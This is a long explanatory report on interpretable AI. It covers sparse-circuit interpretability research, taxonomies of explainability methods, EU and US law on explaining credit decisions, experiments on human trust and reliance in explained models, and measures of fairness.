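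Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to omit the second bracket. The full model did make this mistake, which is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a match with known behaviour would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

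Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand, even though they chose ones that looked simple. Some neurons in the circuits still have several meanings, particularly in harder tasks.

The greatest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with the same ability. Gao and colleagues also could not keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both problems as unsolved. Researchers have built larger models by accepting less sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with 416 million parameters, but even the sparsest keeps a tenth of its weights, about 42 million.

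### Do the small circuits show what the model really does?

Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's experiment on simple stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but that the circuits did not always show how the full model worked. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", a nonsense rule that the model had no reason to learn. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95 percent accurate, while a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

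Another task used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged …", where the right answer is "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get all of these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second method. But many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences.

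Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. The search removes parts of the model until only a small working circuit remains, and that circuit may work in a way the original model never did. Drori also replaced the removed parts with zeros. Gao and colleagues used the parts' average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The bracket explanation is less open to this criticism because Gao and colleagues confirmed its prediction on the full model.

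Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, collected the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked a language model to write a rule describing them. A rule might be that the weight matters after verbs of speaking, such as "called" or "shouted". They then tested the rule on new text, where it had to account for at least 75 percent of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text.

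On the strictest test, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in Drori's had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but most of the remaining weights have no short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### How far are these models from the strongest ones?

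Steerling allows a limited explanation of every answer, while the sparse models allow a much fuller explanation of a few simple skills. Steerling also has more than a hundred times as many parameters as there are nonzero weights in the largest sparse models that Gao and colleagues could keep interpretable. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

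Both are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Steerling scores below several open models of the same size from 2024. Guide Labs believes its results show that an explainable frontier model is feasible, partly because the concept module would take up a small share of a larger network. That calculation assumes the list of concepts stays the same length, but a more capable model might need many more concepts to describe what it knows.

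Gao and colleagues consider their method infeasible for training a frontier model or for fully explaining an existing one. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look for the same circuits in stronger models. They have also begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted.

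## How are classifications of explainability used to make AI systems transparent?

Few organisations will train a new language model to be explainable, as Guide Labs and OpenAI did. A bank or hospital usually has a model already, or a short list of candidates, and needs to decide what to explain, to whom and by which method. Researchers publish classifications, or taxonomies, to guide these choices. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have created duties to explain decisions, but these duties do not follow the researchers' categories.

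### Dividing the subject by stage, component or workflow

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis et al.) reviews earlier classifications and proposes a broader one. The simplest classification it reviews, from Minh et al. (2022), follows the order of the work, with categories for pre-modelling, interpretable models and post-modelling. A team can use these categories to schedule its work, but a cause and its effect can fall into different categories. For example, recoding BMI as a yes/no feature for obesity happens before modelling, but the benefit appears during modelling, when a table of four averages predicts as well as a regression.

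A classification by component separates the data, the features, the model and the data pipeline, which is the software that turns raw records into features. The pipeline deserves its own category because it can make explanations misleading. For example, if it replaces a missing income with the average, a lender may tell an applicant that she received points for a middle income she never reported.

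Ali and colleagues (2023) have separate categories for explaining the data, inherently explainable models, post hoc methods and evaluating the explanations. This classification comes closest to dividing the subject by the source of explainability.

Paterakis and colleagues found that most surveys concentrate on explaining predictions. Their framework, holistic explainable AI (HXAI), covers the whole workflow in six components: the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel that communicates the explanation. They are particularly concerned about the handover of a model, when an engineer may think a ranked list of influential features is enough, while a road-safety manager wants to know what a feasible change would achieve and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. HXAI therefore includes 112 questions that a team can use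 as a checklist. The questions are meant for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, a list that leaves out people such as rejected loan applicants.

| Classification | Architecture | Data | Interaction | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, during and after modelling | During | Before | No category | How a choice at one stage affects the next |
| Data, features, model and pipeline | Model | Data, features and pipeline | No category | Who needs the explanation |
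| Data, model and post hoc methods | Model | Data | No category | Why simple models suit some data and not others |
| Whole workflow (HXAI) | Set-up and learning process | Data | No category | The people whom a decision affects |

Interaction has no category of its own because these classifications sort methods and tasks, whereas interaction is a property of the fitted model. Most methods for measuring it would count as post hoc methods or as explanations of the model's output. But a team could fill every category by describing its data, documenting its model and calculating a Shapley value for every feature, and still not discover that two features act jointly. This does no harm if the model is additive, but the team would miss nearly everything that matters if the model classifies poker hands.

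### Why taxonomies disagree

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and identifies four approaches to classifying explainability methods. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they work, such as by altering the inputs slightly or by using the model's internal structure, which is useful to people who develop new methods. Others sort methods by their result, such as a list of important features, a simpler substitute model or a set of examples, and help people choose a method for an application. Conceptual taxonomies describe each method along several dimensions, such as whether it is local or global. Mixed taxonomies combine all three approaches, often in a single diagram.

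The same method can therefore fall into several categories. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model by altering the inputs around one case. Different taxonomies classify it as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification, or as feature importance. The first two labels mean the same thing, because "simplification" here refers to building a surrogate, and the third refers to reading the surrogate's weights.

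Other conflicts between taxonomies are harder to resolve by translating the terms. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a neutral starting point to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input. One taxonomy classifies DeepLIFT as based on perturbing the input and integrated gradients as based on gradients. Another classifies integrated gradients as perturbing the input and DeepLIFT as exploiting the network's structure. Both methods combine a comparison between inputs with a calculation inside the network, and each taxonomy classifies each method by only one of these.

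Speith is most critical of mixed taxonomies, which often treat simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as mutually exclusive categories. LIME plausibly belongs to all four. Speith also objects to calling inherently explainable models "transparent", because someone with access to all the weights of a deep neural network can see everything in it without understanding it.

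The review suggests three remedies: a combined taxonomy, a database of methods, and a decision tree that helps people choose a method. The combined taxonomy keeps the separate dimensions, adds how a method works and what it produces, and allows a method to have several values on one dimension. LIME, for example, would be classified as post hoc, local, usable with any model, and based on perturbation. Its outputs would be listed as both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance.

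This solves the problem with LIME, but more dimensions make a taxonomy harder to use. Sokol and Flach, whose work the review covers, list more than 30. The combined taxonomy also has no dimension for feature interaction, so SHAP and a Shapley interaction index could receive almost identical entries, although only the index would show a joint effect. The taxonomy is easy to extend, and a dimension for whether a method reports joint effects would be more useful than many of the existing ones.

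### One refused loan

The lender with the points table, which starts at −2 and approves totals of at least 0, illustrates what these categories mean for a person. Suppose a man applies with the following record.

| Feature | His record | Points | Most he could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | One | −1 | 4 |
| Income | Middle | +1 | 3 |
| Time in job | Under two years | −1 | 2 |
| Housing | Rents | −1 | 2 |

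His total is −4, so the lender refuses the loan.

The architecture is easy to disclose. The lender can tell the applicant that the model adds points for four features and compares the total with a threshold. With the table of points, he could check the sum himself. The lender might not want to publish the table, since competitors could copy it and applicants could tailor their answers to it. A regulator can inspect it without those risks.

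As for the data, the applicant mainly needs to know which records the lender used. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with a similar name, correcting the mistake adds 4 points and gets him the loan. He can't tell from his own file whether a missed payment *should* lower his score by 4 points. To judge that, someone would have to examine the past customers in the training data and find out what the lender counted as a default.

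As before, the threshold makes the features act jointly on the decision. A clean payment record alone would have been enough for approval. Without it, he would have needed any two of the other three improvements.

Suppose a second lender uses the same table but subtracts three more points from renters who have been in their job for less than two years. An applicant with no missed payments, but otherwise the same record as the first man, scores −3. If he had either owned his home or worked longer in the same job, he would have scored 2. Both lenders could truthfully give "time in job" and "housing" as reasons for refusal. But the second man needs to change only one of these, while the first would need to change both if his missed payment stayed on file.

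Different readers need different parts of this information.

| | Applicant | Lender's staff | Regulator or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the lender reaches a decision, in outline | The points and the threshold | The full model and how the lender trained it |
| Data | His own records and their sources | What each feature means and when it is unreliable | Training data, labels and error rates |
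| Interaction | Which changes would be enough, alone or together | Which features to read together | Tests for joint effects across all applicants |

A lender using a black-box model could still supply much of the information in the applicant's column. It could change the applicant's recorded values, run the model again and report which changes led to approval. This explanation is post hoc, but it doesn't approximate the model, because the results come from the model itself. The lender could not be sure it had found the shortest list of changes, and it would have no simple points table to show its staff.

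### The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

The most important European ruling on the subject began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she could not tell from the score alone why she had been refused. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

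The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), an organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The court makes much the same distinction as Speith between access to a model and understanding it.

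For the man with the missed payment, a good answer under this ruling would list the four records and the changes that would have led to approval. The ruling therefore covers the data directly, and it can cover joint effects if the organisation describes combinations of changes. It does not require any particular architecture, but the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a surrogate such as LIME, which describes a simplified model that nobody used to make the decision.

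An organisation cannot refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even when another company refuses the application. These rules may change. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reported on 13 August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate bill to amend the GDPR.

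### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. Kowalski points out, in discussing the European Commission's draft guidance, that having a human reviewer doesn't take a system off this list.

Article 13 requires the provider to make these systems transparent enough for the deployer, here the lender, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also cover the system's accuracy and, where relevant, its input and training data. The article therefore covers both the model and the data, but it does not separately require providers to report feature interactions. A provider should probably mention an interaction if the lender would otherwise misread the output.

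The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text of the article, which entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so the right can apply when a loan officer usually follows the score but makes the final decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR largely covers fully automated refusals.

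The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. High-risk systems that fall under the EU's product safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The regulation gives delays in setting up technical standards and national authorities as the reason.

The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. The article is in a different chapter of the act, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, has no exception for that chapter. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, so the right formally applies already. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III do not apply until December 2027. The European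 Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the "corresponding obligations" as postponed too. The guidelines are not binding and do not mention Article 86 by name, but the later date seems more likely in practice.

Some borrowers may never benefit from Article 86. The amended act exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market before the rules for it apply, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a copy that a lender installs in 2029 could be exempt if the software was first sold in 2026. Read literally, the exemption also covers the lender's duties as a deployer, including Article 86. Systems that public authorities use, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

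Article 86 also leaves unclear how much an explanation must contain. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, applies the reasoning of the Dun & Bradstreet case and argues that an explanation should contain enough for someone to notice possible breaches of the act, such as biased data or poor validation, and complain to an authority. This would extend the right from the applicant's own records to the training data. The purpose is sensible, but Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and an applicant is badly placed to judge how well a model was validated.

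Authorities have stronger powers. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which may have to request it from the company. The EU's AI Office can also order companies to explain the systems it supervises and give it access to them.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an *adverse action notice* that either gives the specific principal reasons for the decision or tells applicants that they can request them. A lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty covers every kind of model, however complicated.

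Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons a lender gives must be factors that it actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

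Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in more than one way. It can pick the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using either the average for all applicants or the average for those whose totals were at or just above the pass mark. These methods can disagree even for a simple points table. If every combination of values is equally common and the second group has totals of 0 or 1, the comparisons for the man with the missed payment are as follows.

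| Feature | His points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Income | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Time in job | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Housing | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Compared with all applicants, the rejected applicant falls short only on time in job and housing, but compared with those who narrowly passed, his largest shortfall is on missed payments. A notice based on the first comparison could therefore omit missed payments, the only feature that would have reversed the decision by itself, while a notice based on the second would list it first. The model is the same and fully readable in both cases, so an explainable architecture does not determine which explanation a person receives.

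In an additive model, the comparison with all applicants ranks the features by their Shapley values. This makes SHAP a natural choice for lenders with more complicated models, but a notice based on it would hide joint effects. The renter at the second lender would learn that his job and housing counted against him, but not that changing either one would have been enough.

The American and European rules reach different sources of explainability.

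| Rule | Who explains to whom | Status in late 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation to the person | In force | Personal data and how the decision used them; joint effects if the answer covers combinations of changes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | The model's output and, where relevant, its data |
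| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person | Formally from 2 August 2026, but probably usable from 2 December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | Lender to applicant | In force | Separate features, without joint effects |

### Should high-risk systems have to use inherently explainable models?

None of these rules specifies which kind of model a lender must use. Rudin thinks the law should go further for high-stakes decisions. As Speith notes, Rudin believes that inherently explainable models can solve most and perhaps all machine learning problems satisfactorily, given enough time and expertise. One of Rudin's proposals would ban black boxes in certain high-stakes uses whenever an explainable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate explainable models are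 on the same task.

Credit scoring suits such a rule because a ban would have reduced accuracy only slightly on FICO's loan data. A regulator can also read the whole of a small model before anyone applies for a loan, whereas explanations of single decisions come after the harm, and each applicant sees only one of them. Applicants also can't easily check a surrogate that the lender built, chose and described. With a points table, an outsider could at least see that a notice had left out the missed payment.

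The rule would be much harder to justify for images, speech and text. High-risk uses include biometric identification and some medical devices, and no small additive model can read a scan from its pixels as well as a neural network. Building explainability into a language model may also reduce its performance, judging by Steerling's scores. If a black box detects tumours more accurately, few patients would want a hospital to replace it with a model that is easier to understand.

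Even on tabular data, lawmakers would struggle to define the permitted models. A list of architectures would allow a regression with 10,000 obscure features but ban a network whose additive structure makes every curve visible. Speith adds that large models of supposedly explainable types may also need post hoc methods. Merry and colleagues propose a test that would avoid a fixed list, but somebody would have to check each explanation, and their own published example contains errors.

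Regulators could accept post hoc explanations without accepting every plausible one. They could distinguish statements that a lender has confirmed by running the model, such as "with no missed payments, the model would have approved this application", from the weights of a surrogate model. A confirmed statement meets the need the court identified in the Dun & Bradstreet case, though it doesn't show how the model treats other applicants.

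For decisions based on tables of records, Rudin's milder proposal seems the best place to start. It would require the lender, who has the data, to measure how much accuracy the black box adds instead of arguing about accuracy in general. The lender would have to use a modern explainable model for the comparison, since a poorly fitted regression would make almost any black box look necessary. The regulator would still have to decide how large an advantage justifies using a black box.

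## Do people trust explainable models for the right reasons?

Laws that require explanations and proposals to prefer readable models are based on the assumption that people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. Researchers have tested this by asking people to make predictions or decisions with a model's advice and varying what they learn about the model.

*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting the system's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. Reliance is *appropriate* when someone accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

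Suppose three doctors each make 100 yes/no decisions with a model that is right 80 times. Anna always follows it and gets 80 right. Ben accepts 75 of its correct recommendations and 5 of its incorrect ones, and gets 90 right. Carla follows it 80 times but picks those cases at random, so on average she gets 68 right. Ben and Carla rely on the model equally often, but Ben does better because he can usually tell when it is wrong.

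### Pricing apartments with a readable model

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited from a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and was either "clear", with its coefficients shown on the screen, or a black box. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. Differences in their behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

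The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box did, but they followed its advice no more closely. On average, people would have made better estimates by copying the model.

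The test ended with two unusual apartments, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people with a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave nearly the same results, except that the difference in confidence disappeared.

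The models made this mistake because they lacked an interaction. A third bathroom presumably adds less value to a one-bedroom apartment than to a large one, but a purely additive model can't represent that. Seeing the coefficient for bathrooms did not lead people to notice the problem.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before learning about the model, and the clear models no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People with the clear model again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

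Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the problem information overload, though "distraction" may be a better word, since two coefficients were enough to cause it. "Overload" fits the clear eight-feature model more naturally. In the first two experiments, participants who saw that model had the worst results for guessing its predictions, following them and estimating prices.

A readable model can still help people find its mistakes when they are deliberately looking for them. The researchers chose the unusual apartments by looking at the coefficients and noticing how heavily the models weighted bathrooms. Being able to read the model did not help people who were trying to price an apartment.

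The experiments varied the number of features and whether people could see the architecture. Every model was a weighted sum, so neither the architecture nor the feature interactions varied.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Later research also found small effects on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, so this result gives little evidence of whether the trust was justified. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) measured how far people moved their estimates towards a model's. Telling people the true outcomes had the largest and most reliable effect. Making the model interpretable had a modest effect that depended on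 which cases the analysis included.

An explanation can make people rely on a model more without helping them tell when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of incorrect advice that they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The paper counts the overall result as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve this measure of reliance.

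*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people with no experience of AI trusted its incorrect suggestions almost as often as its correct ones when given written explanations (73.3 and 76.7 percent). Experienced people distinguished between the two better with written explanations, trusting 36.9 percent of the incorrect suggestions and 51.1 percent of the correct ones, but with bar charts they trusted 59.0 percent of the incorrect ones.

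Some other kinds of explanation don't affect reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose between their own estimate of a house's price and an AI's. Neither feature importance scores nor examples of a single changed value that would alter the prediction affected their choice. Giving ranges of values made people choose the AI's estimate more often, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

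To measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately, researchers need to know what those people would have decided alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 photographs.

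Some people saw no explanation. Others saw a feature-based explanation, which highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, or an example-based one, which showed two similar pictures from its training data. The rest saw the two similar pictures with highlighting.

| Explanation | Wrong answers changed to the AI's correct one | Correct answers kept when the AI was wrong | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
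|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 |
| Feature-based | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 |
| Example-based | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 |

People who saw examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw only highlighting. But they gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. They were more willing to follow the AI in general, and their accuracy improved no more than that of people who saw no explanation.

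In another part of the study, participants tried to work out the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, good examples made them 34 percentage points better at this than good highlighting did. By this measure, the examples made the AI easier to understand, but they also seem to have made its mistakes more convincing. This is plausible because two photographs of the wrong species can seem like good evidence if they look like the bird in question. Casolin and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact differences.

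All these experiments varied the explanation rather than any of the three sources of explainability. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and listed both feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect. Interventions that made people think harder about the case, or gave them a second opinion, worked better. But 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, who may use explanations differently from doctors or loan officers.

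### When better understanding lowers trust

People who discover that a model is unfair should usually trust it less. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested whether they do, with 818 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw seven cases in which a model recommended approving or refusing a loan, with charts explaining its recommendations.

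The model was a set of boosted trees using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was badly biased, approving 24 percent of men but only 1.4 percent of women in a test set. One of the seven cases compared a man and a woman whose other features were identical, and the model approved one and refused the other.

Participants answered questions that tested their comprehension, such as which feature mattered most. They also rated how fair and accurate the model was, and said whether they would trust it to decide on loans for themselves and others.

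The researchers first divided 438 people among six existing kinds of chart. Comprehension scores were highest for LIME's bar charts (41.2) and much lower (23.9) for curves that show how the prediction would change if one feature changed. Yet people trusted the model most when they saw these curves.

Across all six charts, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28. Perceived bias seems to explain it. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying these gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect of its own.

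Correlations can't show what causes what, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Making the model fairer | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
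| Making the bias less visible | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The fairer model had to approve men and women at similar rates, and likewise older and younger people. This lowered its accuracy only from 81.4 to 79.0 percent, and people trusted it more. The researchers also made the unfair model's bias harder to see, without changing the model, by using a more complicated chart with extra curves that appeared when someone pointed at a feature. This chart raised trust, compared with a simpler one, almost half as much as making the model fairer did. A company that judges its explanations by how much customers trust them could therefore choose the ones that hide its model's faults.

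The experiments don't fully isolate perceived bias as the cause. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. The fairer model probably made different recommendations, so people may have trusted it partly because they liked its decisions. Some participants also considered the model discriminatory just because it listed sex or age as a feature, even when they saw the fairer version. The study measured trust with a questionnaire, so it can't show whether people would have overruled the unfair decisions.

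However, distrust can make people check a system's claims. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust in the AI correlated negatively with use of the underlying evidence (−0.29) and positively with use of the AI's explanation (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations but calls the questionnaire scores "subjective reliance", so comparing studies requires checking what each one measured.

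Low trust in a good model makes people's estimates worse. The people pricing apartments would have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to the model's predictions, which were usually better than their own.

### Hard charts and false confidence

Even an exact explanation can be hard to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people how demanding they found the curves of additive models. Across 144 plots, a simple formula based on the number of kinks in a curve predicted their answers. This is one of the few experiments to vary a property that depends on the architecture, since some additive models learn smooth curves and others jagged ones. Smoothing a curve would make it easier to read, but could also remove a real threshold in a patient's risk.

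*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and a larger number of separate ideas made participants slower and less satisfied.

People may overestimate how much they have understood when an explanation is easy to read. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that neither confidence nor finding an explanation clear is enough to show understanding. The loan experiments support this claim, because people's ratings of their own comprehension had a correlation of only 0.33 with their test scores.

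In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues asked 108 people with management experience to draw five conclusions from an additive model of bicycle rentals. The participants rated the models as very useful, but their conclusions scored less than 2 out of 6 on average for being specific, using the business context and combining several variables. Most only described the plots, for example by noting that rentals increase towards the evening.

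Self-reports are weak evidence about which explanations a lender should use. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people making loan decisions understood feature-based explanations better than counterfactual ones, which describe changes that would reverse a decision. Applicants may still need to know which changes would get them a loan, even if a list of important features feels clearer.

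### The missing experiments on data and interactions

Few experiments change the data or the interactions and then test what people understand. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) comes close to doing this for the meaning of features. It studies a classifier that treats the word "problems" as a sign of a positive review, perhaps because satisfied customers write "no problems". Without an explanation, participants correctly judged whether the model should use the word this way only a quarter of the time. Showing them examples or common patterns made them more likely to think of situations in which the word is a good sign. A strange feature can therefore become meaningful once people see its context, but the experiment varied only the explanation, not the feature.

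Rosenberger and colleagues trained 92 additive models with similar accuracy but different features, numbers of interactions (one to three) and levels of detail in their curves. People in one group rated several models and software chose one to suit them, while people in the other group received a model at random. The software chose 44 different models for 53 people, but the two groups' conclusions were equally good. Because the models differed in several ways at once, we can't tell from this comparison whether removing an interaction makes a model easier to understand. None of the experiments described here varied how noisy the labels were.

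The most direct attempt to show people interactions is a tool called *FINCH* (2025). In one example, it plots predicted bicycle rentals by hour and then adds the condition that it is winter. A dotted line shows the main effect of winter, which lowers the whole curve by the same amount. The gap between this line and the actual prediction is the interaction. Winter reduces rentals by more than the main effect in the morning and by slightly less in the evening.

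Five machine learning experts tried the tool and liked it, rating its usability 82 out of 100, but all of them struggled with the view that separated the interaction from the main effect. Three eventually felt that they understood it. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) found a similar difficulty with explanations of image classifiers. People became confused when several things changed at once because they couldn't separate the effects.

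A test with five experts can't show how well loan applicants or doctors would cope with interactions. A better test would use two equally accurate models with the same features, only one of which contains a strong interaction, and give each person one of them. Researchers could then measure whether people predict the model's output correctly and reject its advice when it is wrong.

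## Does explainability help to find and reduce unfairness?

In the loan experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, people with a better understanding of a biased model saw more bias in it, but such impressions can be wrong. An auditor needs a definition of fairness that yields a number to find out whether a model treats groups unfairly.

### Two measures of fair decisions

Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, collect more than a dozen such definitions. The simplest, *statistical parity*, requires equal rates of positive decisions:

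P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

*Equalized odds* requires equal error rates. People who would repay a loan must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must people who would default:

P(approved | group A, outcome *y*) = P(approved | group B, outcome *y*), for both outcomes.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants would repay, and in group B, 50 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, but it approves 76 people from group A (72 + 4) and only 55 from group B (45 + 10).

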